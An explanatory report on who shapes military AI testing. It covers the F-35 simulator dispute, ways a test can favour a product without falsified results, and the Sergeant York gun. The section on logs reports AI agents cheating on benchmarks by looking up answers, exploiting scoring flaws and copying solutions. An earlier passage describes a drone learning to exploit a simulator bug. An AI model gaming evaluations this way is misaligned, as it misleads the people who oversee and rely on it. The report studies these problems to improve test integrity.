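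Companies can advise NATO, but governments make the decisions. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose members the allies nominate, began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard was meant to help companies and public bodies check that new projects comply with international law and NATO's values. Companies give advice through a separate body, the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, in which senior industry figures have advised the allies' armaments directors since 1968. The group can study a problem and recommend a solution, but it cannot adopt a standard.

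Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has more force than the other frameworks. The Ministry of Defence issued it in November 2024 as a directive that its own staff must follow, and each major part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Companies had some influence at an earlier stage. The directive builds on ethical principles from 2022, when the ministry's AI ethics panel, which could only advise, included people from BAE Systems and Palantir alongside academics.

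British officials also hire companies that work on both AI safety and weapons technology. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Faculty, a London consultancy that had worked with the government's AI Safety Institute, was also developing AI for military drones. Faculty said it helps defence partners build safer and more robust products, has rigorous ethical policies and follows the Ministry of Defence's guidelines. It said governments trust it because it has worked on AI safety for a decade. It would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality.

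The institute studies advanced general-purpose models, not drones, so this work did not involve Faculty assessing its own military products. The Guardian did not report that Faculty had changed any rule for testing drones. Faculty's two lines of work would conflict if the ministry hired it to assess drone software that it had helped to build or that competed with its own. Officials could avoid this by asking firms about such work before awarding a contract, but there may be few firms that have the necessary skills and no stake in the market.

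Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* came out of a 2019 workshop with about 100 people from the armed forces, government, industry and universities. Its authors worked for the Defence Department and for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-funded research centre that develops military technology with companies. They proposed a checklist, a table of ethical risks and, for larger projects, a detailed plan in which the contractor explains how it will meet legal and ethical requirements. As with the American worksheets, the company provides most of the answers to the government's questions.

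Companies, academics and campaigners attend the REAIM summits alongside governments, but only governments endorse the declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first declaration at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. In December 2024, a group of experts that included Americans and Chinese urged governments to consider which testing practices could become legally or politically binding, in the white paper that CNAS summarises. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

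## What happens when a company's simulator supplies the test evidence?

Most of these frameworks call for realistic testing, but testers cannot stage every realistic situation. For example, no American range has a complete modern enemy air defence network for a pilot to fly against, so testers run part of the trial in a simulator. If the weapon's maker wrote the simulator's software, the maker's assumptions about its own product become part of the evidence.

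### Why testers rely on simulators

The best-documented case is the F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Gilmore (2016), then head of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), told the Senate that the test ranges needed new equipment to imitate modern radars. Unless the Air Force installed it properly, he said, testers would be trying the F-35 only against decades-old threats.

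Even a well-equipped range is too small for some tests. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy briefing, Smith (2018) said that testers could not fly a significant percentage of the F-35's planned test points on open-air ranges, and that they could no longer predict what would happen across a whole theatre of war by watching a few aircraft fight a few others.

Autonomous systems also need to be tested many times, because a small change in the scene can change what the software does. To be 95 percent confident that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 flights, testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure. A squadron might take years to fly them and might have to start again after a software update, while a bank of computers could simulate them overnight.

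### How a simulator becomes evidence

Before testers can use a simulator's results, it has to go through verification, validation and accreditation.

Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. For example, a radar echo becomes 16 times weaker when the distance to the target doubles, so programmers check that the simulated echo does too. The developers usually do most of this work because they know the code.

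Validation compares the simulator with the real world. *The F-35*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the process. A test pilot flies over a range fitted with enemy-style radars and missile systems, and instruments record how the aircraft's sensors respond. Engineers then recreate the flight in the simulator and compare the two sets of data. If the real aircraft detects a radar at 100 kilometres and the simulated one at 130, they adjust the model and try again. This takes years and needs both government ranges and the maker's knowledge of the aircraft. Outsiders can help, as the Georgia Tech Research Institute did with the simulator that the F-35 programme eventually used.

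Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. The purpose matters because a simulator good enough for practising a mission may be too inaccurate for scoring one. For the F-35, the military services' test agencies made recommendations, the programme's executive committee decided, and DOT&E judged whether the resulting test would be adequate.

Engineers might validate a simulator against real flights involving two radars, then use it to model a battle with twenty. They can't check the results for the larger battle directly, because they can't stage it, which is why they needed a simulator. Someone has to judge how far to trust the model beyond the flight data, and the people who built it know most about where it is weak.

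### Lockheed Martin's simulator

Lockheed's engineers had been working on a test simulator, the Verification Simulation (VSim), since 2001, according to POGO. Pilots would sit in mock cockpits and fly against simulated enemies while the F-35's own mission software ran. The programme office had also planned to use Lockheed's own simulator to check whether the company had met its contract.

In 2011 the programme office reviewed a plan for a government-built simulator but chose Lockheed, despite what POGO calls the potential for conflicts of interest. The programme had received an extra $250 million for the simulator after a 2010 restructuring. A few years later, DOT&E warned in *F-35 JSF*, a chapter of its annual report, of a significant risk that nobody would be able to show that VSim represented the aircraft accurately.

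DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* chapter for fiscal year 2015 reported that the programme had collected less than 10 percent of the comparisons it originally planned between the simulator and flight tests. Most of those showed significant differences. The models of how the F-35 flew were generally on track, but the models of its sensors were often unstable or badly adjusted. DOT&E blamed poor leadership and management by both Lockheed and the programme office. DOT&E did not report whether the errors made the F-35 look better or worse, so they are not evidence that Lockheed had favoured its own aircraft.

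The accreditation rule worked as intended in October 2015, when Marine Corps pilots used VSim to rehearse for the coming operational test. The pilots learned useful lessons, but the test team could not use the results to assess how well the F-35 performed because nobody had accredited the simulator.

### The government's replacement

In September 2015 the programme office took the work away from Lockheed and gave it to a team led by Naval Air Systems Command, which was to build the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE). According to DOT&E, it did so because Lockheed had sharply raised its price for finishing VSim, partly to cover work it should already have done.

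DOT&E had criticised VSim for years but did not agree to the change. It argued that the Navy had badly underestimated the work, that the promised savings were not credible and that the JSE could not be ready for operational testing in 2018. The government would have to provide new facilities, replace Lockheed's simulated battlefield and pay Lockheed to connect its F-35 model to the new one. The change would also affect the F-22, an older fighter whose next operational test depended on Lockheed's battlefield. And a government team would need the same missing flight data to validate its simulator.

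DOT&E was right to doubt the schedule. The Navy's team planned to have an accredited simulator, the JSE, in May 2019, but DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2016 called that date "not credible". Talks with Lockheed over its model of the aircraft, F-35 In A Box, had made very little progress that year. DOT&E saw good progress in late 2019, but its next report put the delay at more than three years. Defense Daily reported that the programme at one point asked three universities whether the JSE was feasible. Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic.

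Lockheed and the government were also fighting over who controlled the software. The original 2001 F-35 contract did not require Lockheed to hand over VSim. According to Defense Daily, Lockheed later argued that it could restrict the use of nine of the software products because it had developed them at its own expense. The Navy complained that the restrictions locked it in to Lockheed, and it wanted the right to hire another company. It also argued that the software had never worked properly. In December 2022 a judge at the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals refused to rule for the Navy without a full hearing. The judge wrote that the Navy had ordinary remedies for faulty goods if the software didn't work, and that it was unclear why it should get wider rights instead.

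Accounts differ on how much the dispute delayed the test. The programme said that the trials did not need the nine products, while Inside Defense reported that the dispute had held up work on integrating the jet into the JSE. The two sides settled in March 2024, after nearly five years of litigation. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that the agreement allows further deliveries of the aircraft model. Inside Defense's *Lessons learned from F-35* reports that the agreement also lets government programmers help maintain and extend the F-35's onboard software for the first time. It adds that the Air Force now intends to buy such rights for its future weapons.

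### What the switch cost and gained

The executive committee finally accredited the JSE, "with limitations", on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for that year records 65 remaining deficiencies, some in the model of the F-35 itself. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the test would be adequate. Pilots then flew all 64 scored trials within the month. In 11 they defended against enemy aircraft, in 22 they tried to stop cruise missiles, and in 31 they fought past aircraft and air defences to attack targets.

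By then, eight years after the switch, Lockheed had built more than 900 F-35s. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, 23 years after development began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). The total cost of the switch is harder to determine, and no one can know whether Lockheed would have finished sooner, given how little of VSim it had validated by 2015.

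In return, the government got a test against modern threats that no range could provide. It owns the simulator's interfaces and can add other aircraft, but it still depended partly on Lockheed. In the Navy's 2018 design, F-35 In A Box, which represented the aircraft being tested, was the only part of the JSE outside the government's direct control.

DOT&E's final report on the F-35, from February 2024, is classified, so the public does not know what the 64 trials showed about the aircraft or how much the 65 deficiencies mattered. Lockheed is known to have supplied a central part of the evidence, but nothing published shows that its model hid a fault or helped a worse aircraft to pass.

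### When one simulator trains and grades

Lockheed designed the F-35 without the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), so a trial there could still produce results its engineers didn't expect. An AI pilot, by contrast, may learn all its tactics in a simulator. If the armed forces then use the same simulator to train the crew and to score both the crew and the AI, an error in the simulator will not show up in any of the results.

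Suppose a company trains a reconnaissance drone in a simulator where enemy jamming cuts off satellite navigation for two seconds at a time, but the enemy's real jammers cut it off for twenty. The drone learns to hold its course until the signal returns. At 25 metres a second, it flies 50 metres without satellite navigation in the simulator, but it would fly 500 metres in the war, perhaps straight over enemy guns. The crew have also learned not to take over, because they trained in the same simulator, where the signal always returns within two seconds.

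The drone completes 990 of its 1,000 simulated missions. Running another million would measure the success rate more precisely, but the result would still be wrong because the jamming would be too mild in all of them. Nobody has falsified anything, and the two-second figure may have come from an old intelligence report. A few flights against a real jammer would expose the mistake.

Training by trial and error can make such mistakes worse, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator. If a programming error stops simulated radars from detecting anything below 30 metres, the drone may learn to fly at 29 metres and score well. Human pilots might find the radars' failure suspicious and report it.

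The military has good reasons to use the same simulators for testing and training. Realistic simulators are expensive, and pilots who use them every week may notice faults that testers missed. The commander of AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, has praised the JSE as a place for both testing and training. But the two need different levels of accuracy. When the F-35 programme moved the JSE under its training-systems office, DOT&E called the decision concerning, because the simulator still had to be accurate enough for scored trials.

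Sharing also makes a company's control over its model more important. In 2023 the data-rights dispute with Lockheed threatened to keep pilots at a new Air Force simulator from training on the latest version of the F-35, according to Defense One's *Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator* (2023).

Simulators will probably supply more of the evidence. In a 2025 review, GAO advised the F-35 programme to make more use of digital models that developers can test in a simulated environment, so that upgrades reach pilots faster. This is a sensible way to find faults early, but the final test still needs some evidence from outside the simulator the developers used.

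### Who sets the standards for simulators

Synthetic training environments are linked simulators in which crews practise together on virtual terrain. Lockheed Martin sells both these simulators and aircraft. In August 2024 it won a contract worth up to $3.91 billion for F-35 training and simulation systems, according to EnvZone's *$3.91 Billion Lockheed Martin Contract to Oversee F-35 Training Systems Development* (2024). Other sellers include CAE of Canada and Britain's BAE Systems, which bought Bohemia Interactive Simulations in 2022.

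Simulators from different companies need common standards if a pilot in one is to see a tank in another. Company engineers, officials and academics do much of the work on these standards in the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO). One of its main standards, Distributed Interactive Simulation, defines the messages that simulators exchange about each vehicle's position and movement. Another, the High Level Architecture, sets rules for how separate simulations share data and coordinate their timing. NATO member countries also run joint studies through the alliance's Modelling and Simulation Group, where company experts can take part.

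The sellers' best argument for taking part is that shared standards let buyers change supplier. If an army's tank simulator uses standard messages, the army can replace it without replacing the helicopter simulator connected to it. Switching was harder with VSim, where Lockheed had tied its F-35 model so closely to its own simulated battlefield that moving the model to the JSE meant restructuring it. For the JSE, the Navy used government-owned software that works with both of SISO's standards and let companies connect their own models through government-controlled interfaces.

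A standard connection doesn't give the buyer rights to the model on the other side, as the long dispute over F-35 In A Box shows. Nor does it make the model accurate, since two simulators can exchange correctly formatted messages about jamming that is ten times too weak. So a company that helps write a message format may gain a commercial advantage, for instance if the format suits its existing products, but it has little chance to make a weapon look better than it is. It would have more chance to do that in decisions about how closely a simulator must match reality. SISO has published general guidance on verification and validation, but accrediting officials still have to decide how close is close enough for a particular test.

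### Ender's Foundry

The Pentagon hopes to build simulations much faster through Ender's Foundry, one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy. It also hopes the project will speed up what the strategy calls "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". This seems to mean that simulation results would influence how engineers build systems and how troops use them, and that experience from both would improve the simulations.

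Each project has one leader and reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). CDAO, which leads Ender's Foundry, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

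Faster feedback could help correct errors like the mild jamming if some of it comes from real equipment. If a drone lost its signal for twenty seconds during an exercise, engineers could correct the simulator within days. But if the feedback comes mostly from other simulations, developers could spend months adapting a drone to jamming that does not exist.

Scale AI, in a paper on using AI agents in wargames, praises the strategy for launching Ender's Foundry and calls for a surge of experiments across the armed forces, with common standards, rigorous evaluation and "clear pathways into doctrine, training, and operational adoption". Scale sells AI to the Pentagon and would probably benefit from such a surge, though its call for rigorous evaluation is reasonable. The faster simulated results become doctrine, the less time anyone has to compare them with real trials. The strategy's brief description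 of Ender's Foundry leaves open who will make that comparison, and whether a company may train a model in its own simulator and then supply the same simulator to test it.

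## How can a test favour a product without false results?

A weak product can pass a test without anyone falsifying a result. The people who plan a trial choose the conditions, the number of runs and the measure of success, and the people who write it up decide what to leave out. A company that makes some of these choices can bias the outcome in its product's favour, deliberately or by accident.

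Suppose the Army will buy the imaginary video tool only if its recognition model identifies at least 90 percent of images correctly. The figures for this model are invented. Armed forces publish few test results, so most of the real evidence comes from civilian benchmarks. It shows what could happen in a military test, but not how often it does.

### Which images go into the test

The model correctly identifies 95 percent of clear images, but only 60 percent of images spoiled by dust, snow or darkness. The pass mark is 90 percent. If 90 percent of the test images are clear, the model scores 91.5 percent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60) and passes. If only half are clear, it scores 77.5 percent and fails. It passes as long as no more than one image in seven is spoiled.

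The Air Force had a similar problem with a real model in 2021. An experimental program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. It was right only about 25 percent of the time on data from a sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 percent in that headline was the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, not an earlier test score. The angle and the number of missiles both changed, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop in accuracy.

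Planners may use mostly clear images because they have more of them. According to the article, the military has plenty of imagery from some viewpoints and very little from others, and Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. A test set with 90% clear images may even be correct if the drones will fly over a desert where nine days in ten are clear, but the score would mislead a commander in the Baltic. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends benchmarks for particular regions and conditions, which would give that commander a more useful score.

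Less visible test conditions can matter just as much. *Benchmarks as Software* audited Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Switching the software that connects a model to its tools lowered the same model's accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. Allowing more resources per task closed the gap, because the agents had been running out of time. A company that proposes a test's time limit could therefore greatly affect the score without changing any of the questions.

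### Which trials count

Suppose the Army tries the tool on 40 live flights and it finds the target on 30, a success rate of 75 percent. The testers strike out six of the ten failures as invalid because the video link dropped, which leaves 30 successes in 34 flights, or 88 percent. If they find a reason to strike out one more failure, the tool passes with 30 in 33, or 91 percent.

Excluding the six failed flights may be fair, since a dropped link reveals little about how well the model recognises vehicles. But the testers should also check the successful flights for dropped links. If the link also dropped on 18 of the 30 successful flights, excluding every affected flight would leave 12 successes in 16 flights, which is still 75 percent.

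AI developers face the same problem with faulty benchmark questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, were broken. Some tests rejected correct work for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete work. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed. A rule against ever excluding a trial would have been unfair to those agents.

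But reviewers disagree about which tasks are faulty. OpenAI's automated review of SWE-Bench Pro flagged 27 percent of tasks, and its human reviewers flagged 34 percent. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who checked the whole set judged 15 to 24 percent unsolvable. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because a task with a lax test is faulty but solvable. Still, a developer that could choose between such lists of faulty tasks after seeing its own results might raise its score by several points.

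After auditing a benchmark on which it reports its own models' scores, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the whole benchmark rather than deleting the tasks its models had failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. That audit found serious flaws in 59 percent of them. Starting with failures is a sensible way to find unfair tasks, but it will mostly miss tasks that are too easy.

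### How many trials are enough

A tool that fails on 9 percent of flights still has about a 6 percent chance of achieving an impressive-sounding record of thirty flights without a failure. From that record, testers can say only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To show that it is below 1 percent, they would need 299 flights without a failure.

Small tests also let mediocre products pass by luck. A model that is right 85 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of reaching the 90 percent mark on a 20-image test, but only about a 3 percent chance on a 200-image test. Good products can fail a small test by bad luck too. A model with a true accuracy of 95 percent would fail the 20-image test about 8 percent of the time, so a company that believes in its product has some reason to ask for a bigger test.

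The usual reason for a small test is cost. Aircraft, crews and test ranges are expensive, and a programme manager may have money for only thirty flights. That is a good reason to fly only thirty, but the test report should then give the range of failure rates that thirty flights can't rule out.

### Picking the best version

A company usually has more than one version of a model. If it has ten, all with a true accuracy of 88 percent, and tests each on a different set of about 260 images, chance alone will scatter the scores around 88, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of two points. The best of the ten will score about 91 on average, three points above its true accuracy. Any one version has a 16 percent chance of reaching the pass mark, but if the company reports only the top score, the Army has an 82 percent chance of seeing a pass.

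The best-known real example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Each visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

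To see how much chance could add to a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete with Meta's. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of their findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and said any developer could test several versions if the site had capacity. By its own calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. The overlapping margins don't remove the problem, because a developer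 that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from this chance variation.

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a version that is really better from picking one that was lucky. Developers usually finish with several candidates, and one purpose of a benchmark is to help them find the best. On a website that never stops testing, new votes gradually correct for luck. A one-off acceptance test doesn't correct for it unless the Army tests the winner again on new images, which brings its expected score back to 88.

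The company must also deliver the version it tested. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a model customised to please human voters. LMArena then added the public version to the site. Willison also criticised LMArena's defence of private testing because it did not address the unpublished scores of rejected versions, which would help outsiders see how well a developer builds models in general. LMArena has since said it will label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel.

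### Test questions in the training data

If the model has memorised a third of the test images and gets 85 percent of the others right, it will score 90 percent. The Army would then be paying partly for memorisation, which doesn't help the model on roads that are new to it.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which studied four base models, language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, made by the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions from the same test in order, with the correct answers and a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96 percent of one programming test this way.

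The researchers then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for any question that a model had reproduced. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. Two of the other models lost less than two points, so leaks on this scale are avoidable.

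A developer can also raise a score without seeing the test, by training its model on similar material. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a rival on a set of Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had compared the answers. The experiment still shows that training can improve results on one test without improving them on another. This matters because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements allowed AI laboratories to receive benchmark data.

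Changing a test's questions can expose both leaked questions and narrow practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that made small changes to 89 programming tasks and the tests that score them. Success rates fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent for the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8 to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A buyer can't tell from the fall alone whether a developer had seen the test or only practised on similar tasks, and some of the changed tasks may be harder.

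Leaks may not change how products compare by much. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models ranked on original and reworded questions. No model moved more than three places. When the researchers added models that others had deliberately trained on the test, one of them fell 17 places on the reworded questions. They conclude that leaks usually help all models about equally. However, the 47 models are several years old, and ERNIE shows that exceptions can be large. Equal leaks could also still mislead a buyer with a fixed pass mark, since they could lift every bidder above 90 percent.

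Most leaks of test questions into training data don't require cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how developers can collect test questions by accident when they copy large parts of the internet, including blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the answers. It also lists the possibility that developers include questions deliberately to raise a score. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked, including its own, could reproduce answers or exact details from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tasks came from public software projects that many developers use to train models.

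Military images are less likely to appear on the internet, but the firm that labels them, or a developer that has received samples, could still pass them on. A held-out set of new images guards against this, even if the buyer can't see the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun to offer something similar for civilian uses, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Developers submit their models, and the institute runs them on non-public data.

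### What the score compares and measures

A product can look good in a test because it is compared with a poor alternative. If the video tool finds 91 percent of vehicles and unaided analysts find 80 percent, its maker can truthfully advertise an 11-point improvement, even if the same analysts find 93 percent with software the Army already owns.

In an Air Force planning exercise called DASH-2, AI tools generated ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to generate three, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, a summary of a Breaking Defense article. The AI was about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of its plans would have worked. A fairer measure would be the time until a commander has a usable plan, including the time staff spend finding and rejecting bad ones.

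The organisers had good reason to compare the AI with traditional methods if staff use those now. But the AI will normally work with people rather than replace them. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants testers to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its memo cites a Pentagon programme on AI for air combat. Expert test pilots in the programme often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that testing the AI alone would not have revealed.

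The choice of measure can also hide the worst errors. Take a test with 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles, and two competing tools:

| | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles labelled military | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80 | 0 | 92 percent |
| Tool B | 20 | 50 | 93 percent |

Tool B scores higher on accuracy, but it labels half the civilian vehicles as military. Tool A would do much better than Tool B if the Army scored the tools by the danger to civilians.

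A test can also favour a product by measuring its speed but not its accuracy. One Air Force initiative aims to use AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Even if 99 percent of those targets were correct, ten an hour would be wrong, and a test of speed alone would not count them.

Some harm has little to do with how well a model recognises objects. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike on the school in Minab to failures in the military's ageing databases, and reports that a note identifying the building as a school went unnoticed. A model could recognise every building and vehicle in its test and still contribute to a strike like that one, because the error was in the records about the target.

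Test planners often choose accuracy because it is easy to measure. Civilian harm is harder to measure because it also depends on the weapon, the commander's decision and who is nearby, and no one can safely stage those conditions. Testers can still count how often a tool labels civilian objects as military and report that figure separately from overall accuracy.

### What the logs would show

A pass or fail alone also doesn't show how the system reached its result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need logs that record what a system received, what it did at each step and what it produced. For the video tool, the logs would include the original footage, the software version, every box the tool drew and what the analyst did about each one.

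For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, government researchers Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of earlier tests and found that agents had sometimes looked up the answers or exploited weaknesses in the scoring. At least 0.1 to 4.8 percent of runs had succeeded by cheating, depending on the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

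Developers sometimes cheat too. *Agentic safety testing*, which presents a tool for searching large collections of logs, reports widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. After several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that entrants must submit a full log for every run that passes. This helps catch undeserved passes, but if the Army were worried about discarded trials, it would also need the logs of failed runs.

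Companies can benefit from opening their logs. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from a simulated airline help desk and found that, because of faulty tasks, the scores seriously understated how often leading agents could complete a job in all five attempts. They also found mistakes that were not visible in the scores and could be disastrous with real customers.

A company may have sound reasons not to publish its logs. The logs can reveal military tactics, trade secrets or the test questions, and revealing the questions would spoil the test for the next product. These reasons justify keeping the logs from the public and competitors, but not from the government's own testers.

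### Which records would settle the question

Every choice described here has an ordinary explanation, so a choice that favours a product proves little by itself. An auditor would want to know when someone made the choice and whether they already knew the results. The Army would need to establish a motive before accusing a company of cheating, but not before ordering another test.

| Choice | Record to ask for | Sign of an ordinary reason | Sign of a tilted test |
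|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear images | Dated test plan and weather data | The mix matches the places where units will fly | Planners changed the mix after early results |
| Discarded trials | List of all trials, with reasons for each removal | Someone who did not know the outcomes applied one rule to all | Testers looked for faults only among failures |
| Few trials | The calculation behind the planned number | Testers kept to the number and reported the uncertainty | Testers stopped as soon as the score reached 90 percent |
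| Best of several versions | Register of every version and score | The chosen version does as well on new images | Scores are missing, or the company delivered another version |
| Leaked test data | Training records and a list of everyone who had the test | The score holds on new images | The score drops, and the developer had access to the test |
| Weak comparator | Inventory of what units use now | The comparison uses current equipment | The report leaves out a better tool that units already have |
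| Narrow measure | Earlier drafts of the requirement | The measure covers the errors that commanders fear most | Someone dropped a measure after a poor result |
| Unpublished logs | Complete logs, including failures | Government testers can read them | Only the company can read them |

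## What does the history of weapons testing show?

Auditors and members of Congress have examined some older weapons tests in detail, and their records often show who chose the pass mark, who ran the trial and what Congress heard about it. Companies had a part in several of the disputed tests, but military officials made many of the most questionable choices. In one dispute, the Army withdrew a test report that favoured a company's product over the Army's own.

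### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an armoured vehicle with twin radar-directed guns, meant to protect the Army's front-line units from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. To save time, it let Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics develop competing prototypes for 29 months with very little supervision.

The Army set 12 firm requirements and ranked 43 others that the companies could trade off against cost, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). Ford, which won the competition, left out night vision to keep the price down. The Army's rules allowed this, so the seller helped decide which requirements its own product had to meet.

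Ford helped run some of the tests too. Army testers abandoned a seven-month reliability test because the prototype was not fit for it. The project manager and Ford then jointly directed a smaller test, which GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called a departure from normal procedure.

Congress heard little about such problems. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate about a durability and reliability test in which the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. The testers fired about 3,600 rounds before they ran out of time, and they drove less than 300 miles because parts kept failing. The data sheet Congress received recorded only that there had been fewer events than planned.

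The Army ordered its first guns in May 1982, three years before it tested one in realistic battlefield conditions. Ford had offered fixed prices for three yearly batches, but only if the Army placed each order by a set date, whether or not the gun worked. GAO concluded that officials gave those prices too much weight.

In the 1985 tests, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army checked. One of the failures was in the unit that powered and moved the gun, which ran for 36 hours between breakdowns instead of the required 260. The operational test had a different criterion. The gun would pass if the force it protected lost 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than a force protected by the Vulcan, an older gun. The Army ran 51 valid half-hour trials, and four groups of officials evaluated the results:

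| Evaluators | Evidence they relied on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's experimentation centre | Mainly the guns' opportunities to engage aircraft, more than 1,200 of them for the Sergeant York | Ineffective |
| The Army's operational test agency | The trials, minus some in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion, but broke down too often |
| The Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
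| DOT&E, the Pentagon's new operational test office | The same data as the Army | Only a marginal improvement, ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

The experimentation centre preferred to count engagement opportunities because 51 trials in varying conditions were too few to support a firm conclusion. The Army's test agency then reduced the sample further. The Pentagon defended the Army's process, telling GAO that the centre's report was never meant to be final and that later evaluators had more and better data. That may explain why the Army's own groups disagreed, but not why DOT&E and the Army reached different verdicts from the same data.

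In the operational test, helicopters attacked successfully from beyond the gun's range. The Secretary of Defense accepted DOT&E's verdict and cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the Army had received 64. Ford's unusually broad warranty would not have helped, because it covered the contract specifications under controlled conditions, not performance in battle.

A poor gun got into production, and its maker had helped shape the requirements and direct a test. But GAO could not separate the effects of the hurried purchase from those of the gun's technical problems, and the most favourable verdict came from the Army. A similar purchasing strategy worked for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army fielded in about six years, helped by a simpler design and a second operational test before full-rate production.

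### Why Congress created a separate test office

Congress had created DOT&E in September 1983, after the Army ordered its first Sergeant Yorks but before the decisive tests. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress was responding to reports that conflicts of interest among the officials who bought weapons had led to inadequate testing. GAO had supported the bill in testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), which warned that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they performed.

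The bill's supporters blamed Pentagon officials as well as companies. At a hearing that June, Senator William Roth said that contractors obviously wanted to reach production as fast as possible, and so did Pentagon officers and civilians, whose reputations were at stake. He also saw many benefits in speed "as long as we have an independent check". Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reproduces his statement. In *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), Pryor, another sponsor, compared the old arrangement to "students grading their own exams".

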